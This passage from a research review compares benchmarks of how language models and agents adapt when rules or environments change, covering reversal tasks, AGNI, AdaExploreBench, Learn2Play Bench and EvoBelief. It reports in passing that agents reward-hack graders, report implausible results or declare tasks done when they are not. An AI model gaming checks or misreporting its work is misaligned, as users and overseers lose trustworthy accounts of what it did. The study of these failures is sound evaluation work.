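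The same researchers added reversals in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (2026). The chances of winning on the two planets were 80 and 20 per cent, 50 and 50, or 20 and 80. The odds changed once the model had chosen the target planet in at least seven of its last ten choices, or after 16 trials if it had not. In a fixed schedule the three pairs of odds repeated in order, and in a random schedule either of the other two could come next. The researchers warned the models in the prompt that the better planet might change several times, and the models had to answer with a single letter.

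| Model | Schedule | Switches after a loss | Perseveration (trials) | Wins out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 118 |
| Gemini-3 Flash | Fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 126 |
| Gemini-3 Flash | Random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 131 |

Perseveration is the number of trials for which the model keeps choosing the previously better planet after a switch. In the human data used for comparison, people changed their choice after about half their losses and perseverated for 2.9 trials. All three models repeated a winning choice more than 93 per cent of the time, so they responded much more to wins than to losses.

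Choosing by coin toss would win 125 times on average, since the two chances always add up to 100 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than that under both schedules, and GPT-5.2 did worse under the fixed one. The design is partly responsible because it penalizes persistence unusually heavily. A model that settles on the better planet soon triggers a change, but one that stays on the worse planet must play all 16 trials before the change comes.

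The random schedule produced more perseveration but also more wins, which the paper interprets as evidence that rigid behaviour can coexist with good overall results. Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation in how the paper defines perseveration. Under the random schedule, the odds can go from favouring one planet to being even and then back to favouring the same planet. Staying with that planet is then correct, but the definition counts it as perseveration. This should happen in about a quarter of the segments with a better planet, and never under the fixed schedule. The fixed schedule therefore gives cleaner evidence of rigidity, and under it DeepSeek-V3.2 still persevered nearly seven times as long as people did.

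Wang, Ward and Zhang also fitted a simple learning model to the choices. For DeepSeek-V3.2 under the fixed schedule, a win moved an option's estimated value 42 per cent of the way towards the latest result, and a loss moved it only 3 per cent. For Gemini-3 Flash, the figures were 25 and 26 per cent, and its persistence came from choosing the option with the higher estimate almost every time. Rigidity that looks similar can therefore have different causes. These figures describe the choices and may not match anything the networks compute.

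### Predicting a switch without making one

Centaur is a language model that Binz and colleagues trained further on human choices from 160 psychology experiments to predict people's next choices. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested whether it could also behave like a person when making the choices itself.

In the reversal task, one option was rewarded 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the odds swapped after trial 50. In the prediction test, Centaur was given a simulated learner's choices and rewards up to each point and had to predict the next choice. It did this better than Llama 3.1, the model Binz and colleagues had built it from. In the other test, Centaur made the choices itself, given only its own earlier choices and their rewards, and it responded less strongly to the reversal than Llama did. In some runs it settled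 on the first option and never switched, and in others it chose each option about half the time, as if at random.

A much simpler system shows how this can happen. Suppose a person makes 100 choices and switches once, shortly after the reversal. A program that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice will be right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first. It is wrong only at the switch, because it then bases its next prediction on the person's new choice. If the program makes the choices itself, it has no human switch to copy, so it repeats its first choice forever.

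Centaur's training included tasks of this kind, so unfamiliarity does not explain its failure. It also made more perseverative errors than people on the Wisconsin test, which its additional training had not covered. In a test of goal-directedness, the model has to make its own choices and receive the results. A high score for predicting a person's recorded choices does not show that the model can adapt, because those choices already reflect the person's adaptation.

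### Nonsense words and interchangeable tools

Experimenters can easily repeat choice tasks like these hundreds of times, and they know the best strategy exactly. The tasks also require no specialized technical knowledge, such as how to configure a server, so a lack of it can't explain a model's failure. But the tasks are standard in psychology, and a model's training data may describe how a good participant behaves. Kennedy and Nowak's prompt named the Wisconsin test and told the model to try a different rule after an error. Li and colleagues reworded their task to limit the role of memory. Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) went further by altering the payoffs and labels in rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma, and found limits in how well models responded to the new incentives.

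In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) used nonsense words such as "baf" and "teq". Each of four words had a correct response, left or right, and at an unannounced point all four responses reversed. A learner that treats each word separately will make a mistake on every one before it recovers, but one that infers the reversal can change its answers to the other three after a single error. Its first response to each of those three words resembles a rat's behaviour in extinction in that it has not yet had feedback on that word under the new rules.

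Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing such inference if accuracy on the trial after the first error was above chance. People met this standard in a larger share of sessions than language models did, and among openly available models the share rose with model size. In the sessions that met it, the models answered about 80 per cent of these trials correctly and people more than 90 per cent. These percentages are high partly because Zeng and Wang selected the sessions by accuracy on the same trial, so the share of sessions is the better comparison.

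Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, applied the card-sorting idea to agents that call software tools. The agents handled scheduling requests with three groups of tools that differed in name and description but did the same job. Only one group worked at any time, and the working group changed without notice during a 90-turn session. At the later change points, Ye split each session into copies, including one in which the working group stayed the same.

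Ye's main score multiplies together the share of calls that went to the working group after each change, so an agent that sends half its calls there after each of two changes scores 0.25. GPT-5.5 scored 0.27 when the working group switched back to an earlier one and 0.28 in the control, where nothing switched, so the low score had little to do with the change. GPT-5.5 tended to call several groups at once, which used extra calls but still completed nearly every task in both cases. When a group that had never worked before became the right one, GPT-5.5 completed 87 per cent of tasks, against 39 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which often did not call the working group at all.

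Ye then told the agents to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to change groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's average score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, while two weaker models barely improved. The stronger models could evidently confine themselves to the working group, but the original task did not penalize extra calls. With the new prompt, an agent could change groups after a failure simply because it was told to, so the higher scores are better evidence of ability than of a goal.

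## Tests in which an agent's working environment changes

A reversal task offers only a few choices, so the experimenter knows in advance which one will stop working. An agent at a command line can often do the same job in many ways, so a change that blocks one solution may leave others available. Singh and colleagues therefore start with successful runs, look for something about the computer that those runs depended on, and change it. They call this method Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection (AGNI).

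### Building a pair of tasks

GPT-5.5 does most of the work, following prompts that the researchers wrote:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. The task stays in the pool only if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. It reads the attempts alongside a reference solution and lists the assumptions behind them, such as a writable directory or a certain version of a program.
3. It proposes five changes for each relevant kind of assumption. It scores them for how easily someone could build them and how much they would alter an agent's behaviour, and drops near-duplicates.
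4. It builds the changed environment and writes a new solution for it. The instruction and the standard of success stay the same.
5. A grading script checks both solutions in the changed environment. The new one must succeed and the original one must fail.
6. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times, with no information about the change, and must succeed at least once.
7. It reads these attempts step by step. Every success must include an adaptation to the change, and no attempt may include reward hacking.

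Reward hacking here means satisfying the grader without doing the task, for instance by writing the file the grader checks for instead of running the required program. A single attempt at reward hacking rules the task out, even if the grader detects it. Reading the agent's attempts at a task also helps catch cases where it succeeds without using the changed part of the computer, which would involve no adaptation.

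The method produced 345 pairs for evaluation from three collections of command-line tasks: 140 from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.5 also rated the changes from 1 to 5 on whether the condition could arise in practice, and gave 72 per cent of them a 4 or a 5.

Some of the changes produce no error message. In one task, the agent must count the lines in a set of log files that contain the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. The changed environment stores the same text in another encoding, which puts an extra zero byte between the letters, so an ordinary search returns a count of zero. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini identified the zeros as suspicious, inspected the bytes, decoded the files and got the right counts. In another run, the generally stronger GPT-5.5 also identified the zeros as suspicious, but it repeated the search and reported them anyway. An agent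 that only reacts to error messages would fail this task, because the only sign of trouble is an implausible result.

### Results for seven models

Seven models attempted both versions of every task five times, with at most 32 turns per run. On the pairs from Endless Terminals, success fell from 84.1 to 53.4 per cent on average.

| Model | Original task (%) | Changed task (%) | Adaptation gap (points) | Share of successes lost |
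|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 22.5 | 23% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 32.6 | 34% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 18.0 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 15.1 | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 49.2 | 63% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 36.4 | 51% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 40.9 | 63% |
| Average | 84.1 | 53.4 | 30.7 | 37% |

Performance on the original tasks did not reliably predict how well a model adapted. GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash before the change, but about 12 points lower than both after it.

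The average gap was 26.0 points on TB-Lite and 16.5 on Terminal-Bench 2. It was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2 partly because the original tasks there are harder, and the models solved only 56.2 per cent of them. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 fell from 21.1 to 6.9 per cent, or about 14 points, while GPT-5.4-mini fell from 75.9 to 46.6 per cent, or about 29 points. GPT-5.4-mini lost less than half of its successes and Mistral-Large-3 lost two-thirds, so GPT-5.4-mini looks less rigid by that measure, even though its gap in points is twice as large.

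These averages depend on the mixture of mild and severe changes that Singh and colleagues chose for the evaluation, so they do not estimate how much a typical change would reduce an agent's performance. The comparison between models is more reliable because all the models faced the same pairs.

The amount of reasoning also affects the gap between scores on the original and changed tasks. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4-mini solved 85.4 per cent of the original Endless Terminals tasks and 41.5 per cent of the changed ones. At high effort it solved 94.5 and 61.9 per cent, so the gap shrank from 44.0 to 32.6 points. Kimi-2.6 did best on the changed tasks at medium effort and somewhat worse at high effort. The weights and instructions were the same at each level, so the simplest explanation for GPT-5.4-mini's improvement is that extra reasoning made it better at solving problems. The adaptation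 gap can therefore measure goal-directedness only after the experimenter has adjusted it for ability.

### What disclosure recovers

To compare how much models gain when the instruction states the change, Singh and colleagues divide the disclosure gain by the adaptation gap:

recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap

Suppose a model succeeds on 84 per cent of the original tasks, 53 per cent of the changed ones, and 75 per cent of the changed ones when it is told about the change. Its adaptation gap is 31 points, its disclosure gain is 22, and its recovery fraction is 22/31, or 0.71. On the Endless Terminals pairs, the seven models recovered between 59.2 and 82.1 per cent of the gap, averaging 71.7 per cent. The rest of the gap comes from failures that occurred even when the models were told about the change.

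This does not mean that agents fail mostly because they don't notice the change, since disclosure also spares them from having to trace an error to its cause or abandon a half-finished solution.

To find out where the agents got stuck, the researchers had GPT-5.5 label the stages of each run. An agent *recognises* a change when it treats the evidence as unexpected, *diagnoses* it when it identifies what has changed, and *revises* its strategy when a new method clears the obstacle.

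| Model | Recognised | Diagnosed | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.6% | 78.5% | 77.5% |
| Grok-4.20 | 80.0% | 55.3% | 47.1% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 noticed the change equally often, so noticing cannot explain the difference in their success. After noticing it, GPT-5.5 nearly always found the cause and a way around it, while Grok-4.20 often did not. However, GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort and Grok-4.20 ran without reasoning, which may explain some of the difference.

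The last column also needs careful reading because it counts a revision only if it works. An agent that tried four new methods without success would not count as revising, although its persistence would be some evidence that it was pursuing the outcome. The retry figures are more useful for testing whether an agent is following a routine. A retry repeats a failed strategy or makes a superficial change that keeps the failed assumption. Grok-4.20 retried at least once in 40.7 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in 9.8 per cent. After one retry, Grok-4.20's next step was another retry 45 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5.5.

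Giving up early is a different kind of failure. In 31 per cent of runs, Mistral-Large-3 declared itself finished immediately after a failed or incomplete step. On average, the models that adapted best worked for 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on the changed tasks than on the originals, while the three weakest added less than one.

An agent may notice a problem but not change its approach if it trusts a tool's report that nothing is wrong. In one task, the agent must restore an updated biography to a website from the project's history in Git, a program that tracks versions of files. In the changed environment, Git reuses an old decision to keep the outdated text and marks the conflict as resolved. Kimi-2.6 noticed in two runs that the old biography was still there. In one run it retrieved the new text from the history, but in the other it accepted Git's status, saved the old biography and declared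 the job done.

### The part GPT-5.5 plays

GPT-5.5 supplies the assumptions, builds the changes, filters the tasks and labels the runs, and it is also one of the seven models compared. This could bias the results in either direction.

The filter favours GPT-5.5, because every changed task in the set is one that it solved at least once in eight attempts. A task that only Kimi-2.6 could solve would be excluded. On the other hand, the changes target the way GPT-5.5 usually works, so another model might avoid them by working differently. Singh and colleagues found that this rarely happened. The models used the changed part of the computer in 90.7 to 99.0 per cent of their runs on changed tasks, depending on the model and collection. No model avoided it in more than 2.7 per cent of its successful runs.

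Fixed scripts decide whether a run succeeds, so once the tasks are chosen, GPT-5.5's judgments can affect the stage labels but not the success rates. GPT-5.5 may be better at recognising a diagnosis in reasoning that resembles its own, so the stage labels are a less reliable basis for comparing it with Grok-4.20 than the success rates are.

The pairs also lack a control in which the environment changes but the original solution still works, so part of the gap may come from the disruption itself rather than from the need to find a new strategy.

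### Training models to adapt

Singh and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on command-line tasks. They wanted to know whether ordinary practice would make it better at adapting, or whether it needed practice with changed environments. In the table, the plain method rewards only success, while ECHO also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print. All models had fixed weights during testing.

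| Training | Original task (%) | Changed task (%) | Share of successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 7.1 | 20% |
| Plain, ordinary tasks | 56.9 | 11.1 | 20% |
| ECHO, ordinary tasks | 68.7 | 26.3 | 38% |
| Plain, half changed tasks | 56.2 | 27.6 | 49% |
| Plain, each task in both versions | 59.8 | 29.5 | 49% |

Ordinary practice made the model more successful but no more adaptable, since it still kept only a fifth of its successes after a change. ECHO, which has the model predict the terminal's output, nearly doubled that share, although the success rate still fell by many percentage points. This fits the idea that adaptation depends on knowing what actions do, because the model needs that knowledge to predict the output. Practice with changed tasks helped more than ECHO.

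It is uncertain how widely the improvement extends. The test tasks were new to the model, but they came from the same collection and pipeline as the training tasks. On TB-Lite, practice with both versions raised success on changed tasks only from 2.7 to 5.0 per cent.

In a further experiment, the model had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Training with these labels raised success on changed tasks from 29.5 to 37.9 per cent. The researchers then added small rewards for trying new fixes after a failure that the model had labelled as needing diagnosis or revision. The model then diagnosed or revised within two commands of a failure 88.2 per cent of the time, up from 31.5 per cent. But its commands failed more than twice as often, and its success on changed tasks dropped to 25.1 per cent. A model can therefore learn behaviour that looks like adapting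 without succeeding more often, so a tester should not measure that behaviour in place of success.

### Rules that drift during a session

Unlike the AGNI tasks, Wang and colleagues' AdaExploreBench changes a rule that the agent has learned within the session. Its 256 sessions use scenarios from finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. Each session presents 96 cases in 12 batches. A case has eight measured features, three of which determine which of four actions is best. The rule changes after the fifth, sixth or seventh batch.

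Before each batch, the agent may invent up to 16 cases and see what every action would earn in them. These results stay in its context. The cases it has been scored on disappear from its context, although their scores remain. The agent therefore has to get most of its evidence about the rule from the cases it invents.

The main measure is calibrated accuracy, which gives partial credit for actions that are nearly as good as the best:

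calibrated accuracy = (p − b) / (1 − b)

Here p is the agent's average payoff, with each payoff rescaled so that the worst available is 0 and the best is 1. b is the same average for random choice. The score is therefore 0 on average for random choice and 1 for perfect choice.

In one manufacturing case, keeping the current work sequence earns 0.14, reordering the work earns 0.50, authorising overtime earns −0.31 and moving the work elsewhere earns −0.33. Here b is about 0.40. If this were the only case, reordering would score 1, keeping the sequence about 0.28, and moving the work about −0.66.

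Wang and colleagues tested eight models. They also ran seven of the models on two comparison versions of the test, one in which the rule never changed and one in which past cases stayed in the context. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Calibrated accuracy | With no rule change | With past cases kept | Recognition of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3 | – | – | 63.7 |
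| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 62.5 | 66.6 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 67.6 | 70.3 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 50.6 | 33.8 | 25.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 41.1 | 51.5 | 10.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6 | 22.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 12.4 | 28.2 | 13.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 8.7 | 13.8 | 6.3 |

Removing the rule change raised scores by 5.3 points on average, but the two weakest models gained less than one point each. They had hardly learned the first rule, so changing it had little effect on their scores. A small difference between the two versions can therefore result either from failing to learn the first rule or from adapting well to the change.

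GPT-6 Sol also gained less than one point, but in its case this was because it had learned much of the first rule. Its accuracy still dropped when the rule changed. The six models that had risen clearly above chance lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change, and in the last two batches they remained 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. Averages over a whole session can hide such a drop, so the batch-by-batch scores are better evidence about adaptation. If anything, these scores understate the problem, because following the old rule still led to the best action in about half of the later cases.

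Keeping past cases in the context raised scores by 10.3 points on average, twice as much as removing the change did. The models were better at using evidence than at finding it. When GPT-6 Luna was required to test before every batch, it tripled its number of test cases, but its score fell slightly.

Qwen3.8-27B did worse when the past cases were kept. After the change, it almost stopped repeating its earlier tests and probably relied on cases produced under the old rule. Run and Ding consider this mixture of old and new evidence central to learning in changing environments.

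To measure whether the models recognised the change, the researchers asked each one which features mattered and in which direction, once just before the change and once at the end. In 36.3 per cent of sessions the model gave the same answer both times, although one feature had been replaced and another had reversed its effect. The models were also better at learning that a new feature mattered than at recognising that an old one had reversed its effect. They identified only the replacement in 17.7 per cent of sessions and only the reversal in 4.1 per cent.

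GPT-6 Sol made this mistake in the factory session. At first, falling output on a production line called for stronger action, but after the change, rising output did. GPT-6 Sol tested two cases that differed only in the output trend, and the payoffs indicated that stronger action was better when output was rising. Yet in the case with the payoffs above, where output was falling, it moved the work elsewhere, which was the worst option. At the end of the session, it still reported that falling output called for stronger action. The model had the evidence it needed in its context but didn't use it, so this failure is only weak evidence about whether it was trying to earn the payoffs.

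### Unfamiliar rules that stay the same

The rules can also contradict an agent's expectations from the start. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents 20 text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, while working hard achieves nothing. The agent knows its goal and the available actions but must learn the rules from the results of its actions. It plays each game five times, or ten if the game is especially hard, and carries its experience forward in memory while its weights stay fixed.

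The memory makes improvement possible. When Claude Opus 5 kept nothing between episodes, its later scores averaged 5.1 points lower than its early ones, on a scale where 100 is a reference score for strong play. With a full record of earlier episodes, its later scores averaged 11.4 points higher than its early ones.

The games resemble the read-only directory in that the habit that fails comes from training. But the rules don't change during play, and no version of the games has ordinary rules for comparison. A score therefore reflects both the difficulty of the game and the difficulty of giving up an expectation, so it can't be used to calculate an adaptation gap.

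In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between episodes while the rules stay the same. In one, the player must choose dishes for a king with fixed but unknown tastes, and the menu changes each time. In several episodes, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets, although the king accepted some of these dishes and rejected others. An agent that had learned the king's tastes could have kept the same strategy and changed only the dish when the menu changed.

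Agents can also give up on a route too soon. In a game about combining gems, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 tried one combination of advanced gems, which failed. A program that rewrote the agent's instructions after each episode then added an instruction never to combine such gems, which ruled out many combinations the agent had not tried. The agent's score stayed at 83 out of a possible 791. The agent could have been pursuing a high score under a false belief about what was possible, though its repeated play might look like a habit.

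Li and colleagues recruited students to play the same games, with 21 to 30 per game. The best player of each game reached a peak score of 84.3 on average, slightly above the 81.8 of the best agent, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code software. This comparison favours people, because their figure uses only the best of more than 20 players, while the agent's averages the peaks of three attempts. The average participant reached 43.6. Over all episodes, the agent averaged 62.3 and the best players 53.5.

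People varied their play more than the agents did. After a drop in score, the three best human players of each game set a new personal record in the next episode 33 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for agents running on Claude Opus 5. The figure for people is based on only 39 drops, so it is suggestive at most.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can discover unknown rules in visual environments. It gives no instructions, so the player must also work out the goal, and an experimenter cannot hold a stated goal fixed. At the test's launch in March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that people could solve all the environments while leading models scored under 1 per cent. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 per cent on the standard setup by November. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets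 Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize results in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

The same model gained nearly 30 points from a different setup. Li and colleagues found a similar effect when they kept the model fixed and changed the software around it. GPT-5.6 Sol's peak score was 57.0 in one program and 74.3 in another. These results describe a model together with its software, so comparing two models requires the same setup for both. Li and colleagues also point out that ARC-AGI-3 depends on visual skill, unlike their text games.

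Because ARC-AGI-3 scores have risen so quickly, the 22.5-point gap for the April 2026 version of GPT-5.5 in the AGNI tests may be a poor guide to how GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would do. But a high ARC-AGI-3 score does not show that a newer model would have a smaller gap, since a model that discovers new rules quickly may still be slow to give up ones it has relied on before.

### Changes during and between episodes of a game

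The grid game in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* combines several disturbances in a single episode. The agent must collect three pieces of a key and leave through a door while seeing only part of the grid. The hidden weather changes every 25 steps, the game moves the agent to another square every 50, and after 100 steps the agent's movements become less reliable. With all these disturbances active, the four stronger models won 34 to 50 per cent of games on the smallest grid and 26 to 38 per cent on the largest, while a fifth, Qwen3, won almost none.

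The changes are only partly hidden, because the prompt includes a warning that the environment may change and the agent can see in a log when a shift has happened. On the smallest grid, the four stronger models' wins took 23 to 43 steps on average, so a typical win involved at most one change of weather and ended well before the agent's movements became less reliable. These win rates therefore reflect noise and limited vision as much as adaptation to new rules.

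*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent on a rule that changes between episodes. The agent must get through a locked door to reach a box, and only one of three keys fits. After 20 of 40 episodes, the correct key changes without announcement. The language model's weights stay fixed, and a separate store holds rules such as which key opens the door. The agent can use a new rule in its plans only after independent tests support it, and it stops using the rule when later results contradict it.

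In the easiest version of the task, this system succeeded in 83 per cent of episodes before the switch and 78 per cent after it. The same language model without learned rules succeeded in 48 per cent before and 50 per cent after. Its steady score is not evidence of adaptation, because it probably had no learned rule about the key that the switch could invalidate.

In a harder version, where the box can be lifted only with the door shut, the full system's success rose from 62 per cent before the switch to 95 per cent after it. The adaptation gap would be −33 points, but this does not mean that the switch helped, because the system spent many of its early episodes on experiments, and some of what it learned, such as the need to shut the door, stayed true after the switch. When a system is still learning, an experimenter needs a second group of runs without the switch to separate the effect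 of the change from that of practice.

Here too, it is the whole system that adapts. The language model's weights never change, and the program that counts the evidence does part of the work of dropping an old rule. An evaluator who wanted to use such tests in safety decisions would have to test a model with the memory and software it would have when deployed.

### What each design varies

AGNI is the only one of the six designs that reports success rates for the original task, the hidden change and the disclosed change. AdaExploreBench gives better evidence about whether an agent gives up a strategy it learned for itself, because the researchers can see how well the agent knew the old rule. The changing menus in Learn2Play Bench are the closest to a sham change, since they look different but the underlying rule stays the same.

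| Test | What varies | When it varies | What the agent is told | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNI | One assumption about the computer | Before the run | Nothing, except in the disclosed variant | The original task and the disclosed variant |
| AdaExploreBench | Which features matter, and the direction of one | After batch 5, 6 or 7 of 12 | Not when or whether the rule changes | The same kind of session with a fixed rule |
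| Learn2Play Bench | Characters, objects or layout in half of the games; the rules stay fixed | Between episodes | The goal and the actions, but not the rules | The same game with nothing varied |
| ARC-AGI-3 | The environment, which is new to the player | At the start | No instructions | Human players |
| Grid game | Weather, position, hazards and the agent's reliability | During the episode | A general warning and a log of events | Games with one disturbance at a time |
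| EvoBelief's key task | Which key opens the door | After episode 20 of 40 | Nothing about the switch | The same model without learned rules |

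## Pattern completion as a rival explanation

A language model can pass the tests in the last two sections by pattern completion rather than by pursuing the outcome. This can happen in at least five ways, each of which needs its own control. Some of these forms of pattern completion can also make a model persist with a failing action, so they matter for interpreting failures as well as successes.

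### Recognising a familiar task

A model that sees a few worked examples may learn a new task from them or only identify a task it already knows. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) calls these task learning and task recognition. If the examples are film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", a model can recognise the task without checking which review has which label, but it needs correct labels to learn an unfamiliar rule. Even small models could recognise tasks. Larger models and more examples improved recognition only a little, but they improved task learning much more.

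In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) explain how recognition could arise. The parts of a training document usually have something in common, which a model has to infer to predict the next part well. It then makes the same inference about the examples in a prompt. The researchers trained small networks on artificial text of this kind, and the networks did learn in context. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies a Bayesian account to practical, large-scale settings.

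The same inference can explain both abilities. According to *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024), a model quickly retrieves a skill that matches the examples, but it can also learn an uncommon skill from enough examples if it initially gave that skill some probability. Suppose each result after a rule change favours the new rule by four to one. If the model starts with odds of 4 to 1 on the old rule, two results make it favour the new one. If it starts with odds of 1,000 to 1, it needs five. A fast switch may therefore mean only that training included many changes of that kind. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during a model's initial training, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

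A model that recognises a situation may still be pursuing a goal in it. For example, it could recognise a permissions problem and then choose a command because of how it will affect the report. The rival explanation is that the model retrieves a response when it recognises the situation, rather than choosing it for its effect.

A sham change can expose a stock response of this kind. In the file-saving task, the write command could save the report as usual but also print a permissions error about a log file that nobody needs. A sensible agent might check that the report exists, but it has no reason to save it again. If the model saves a second copy as readily as it does after a real failure, it is responding to the message rather than to what happened to the report. The experimenter should penalize extra copies slightly, because otherwise a sensible agent might also save a second one as a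 precaution.

Another control is to rename the actions, for example with nonsense words whose effects the model has to discover. This removes the familiar wording but leaves the structure intact. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur, their model of human choices, still did well on one psychology task after they changed the task's cover story, though *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes their interpretation of Centaur's results on that task. Even if the success is genuine, a model could achieve it by recognising the task despite the new story.

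Counterintuitive rules, like those in Learn2Play Bench, are a stronger test because they make the stock response fail. For example, an experimenter could make saving elsewhere erase the report and make a third attempt at the original command succeed. Success under such rules is good evidence against a stock response, but failure is harder to interpret. A model that was trying to save the report would also be slow to find the strange rule if it assigned that rule a probability of 1 in 1,000.

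### Improving whatever the feedback says

People usually get better at a task as they practise it. A model that has learned this pattern could produce a better attempt just because its context already contains several attempts. Algorithm Distillation trains a network on complete learning histories, and ordinary text contains many drafts followed by corrections. A model trained on either could reproduce the course of a learner's improvement without using the feedback that caused it.

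Kwon and colleagues tested whether feedback matters by changing only the scores in a model's context. Qwen-3.5-9B made up to 50 attempts at each programming problem and could see a sample of its earlier attempts and their scores. It did better than a model with no such record. The improvement was almost as large when the researchers reversed the scores so that the worst programs appeared to be the best, and using random scores or no scores also made little difference.

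In another experiment, six models saw the same five attempts with true, random or reversed scores. Seeing the attempts helped in 147 of 360 combinations of model and problem, but true scores led to better results than both random and reversed scores in only 14 of those. This count is crude because the researchers treated ties as insensitivity to reward, and many of the other 133 cases were probably ties. If scores had no effect and there were no ties, true scores would still come out best in at least a third of the 147 cases.

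Their measurements of copying are more informative. When Qwen was shown no record, 16.3 per cent of its programs matched one of ten stored attempts. Showing it those attempts without scores raised the figure to 34.3 per cent, and marking them all as failures lowered it only to about 27 per cent. True scores made the model repeat good attempts slightly more and bad ones slightly less. But on the researchers' probability measure, the largest effect of a score was only about 14 per cent of the effect of showing the attempt at all.

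These results cover small and mid-range models that received raw records of their attempts. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) reports that performance did drop without the reward. In one task, a model had to recover information it had not seen, guided only by a numerical reward, and its scores kept rising over 200 rounds. Imitating earlier attempts cannot easily explain this improvement, because those attempts did not contain the information. Whether feedback drives the improvement therefore seems to depend on the model and the task.

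The natural control condition is the yoked design from animal learning, in which two animals receive the same outcomes but only one controls them. In the classic version, one dog can end a series of shocks, and its partner's shocks end at the same moments, whatever the partner does. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) describes this design, applies it to two copies of a language model, and found that the copy with control later learned a new task faster. That experiment trained the copies' weights, but the design also works with frozen weights.

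Suppose one copy of a frozen model plays the two-option game and soon wins about 80 per cent of the time. The experimenter then replays its sequence of wins and losses to a second copy, regardless of what that copy chooses. Both copies get the same reward, so the experimenter has to compare their choices. The second copy cannot tell which option is better and should settle on it only about half the time. If it chooses the better option as often as the first copy does, something other than the consequences of their actions, such as the options' names, must be guiding both.

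### Playing someone who adapts

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes a language model, which it calls a simulator, from the characters the model can produce. On this view, a chatbot has no true voice behind its characters. The model continues a text as the character suggested by that text would. If the character is a diligent engineer, the model looks for another directory when a file can't be saved in the first one, but if the character gives up easily, the same model stops after the error.

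The banana exchange described earlier fits this account, since a different instruction could have made GPT-4 avoid the word. But a system that adopts the goals in its instructions would behave the same way, so the exchange does not favour role-play over obedience.

An experimenter can test how much the stated goal contributes by replacing it with one that doesn't require the report, such as listing the installed programs, while keeping the computer and the error the same. The experimenter would also have to remove traces of the old goal from the transcript, because a model can infer from a half-written report that somebody wanted it finished. If the model still looked for somewhere to save the file, its persistence would come from the character or from the usual response to the error. If it stopped looking, the stated goal must have played a part.

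If the model stops when the goal is removed, it may have had the goal or may have been playing a character who had it, since it would stop in either case. A further comparison could keep the goal and change the character, for example by describing the agent as an easily discouraged beginner. If the model then succeeded much less often, although it could still do the task, the character would be controlling how far it pursued the outcome. This comparison is weaker than removing the goal, though, because the description may also work as an indirect request to give up.

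### Treating one's own choice as evidence

An imitator can go wrong by treating its own actions as if an expert had chosen them. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion. In their simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is, so the box the expert opens always contains it. When the model has to choose without that knowledge, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the chance is one half.

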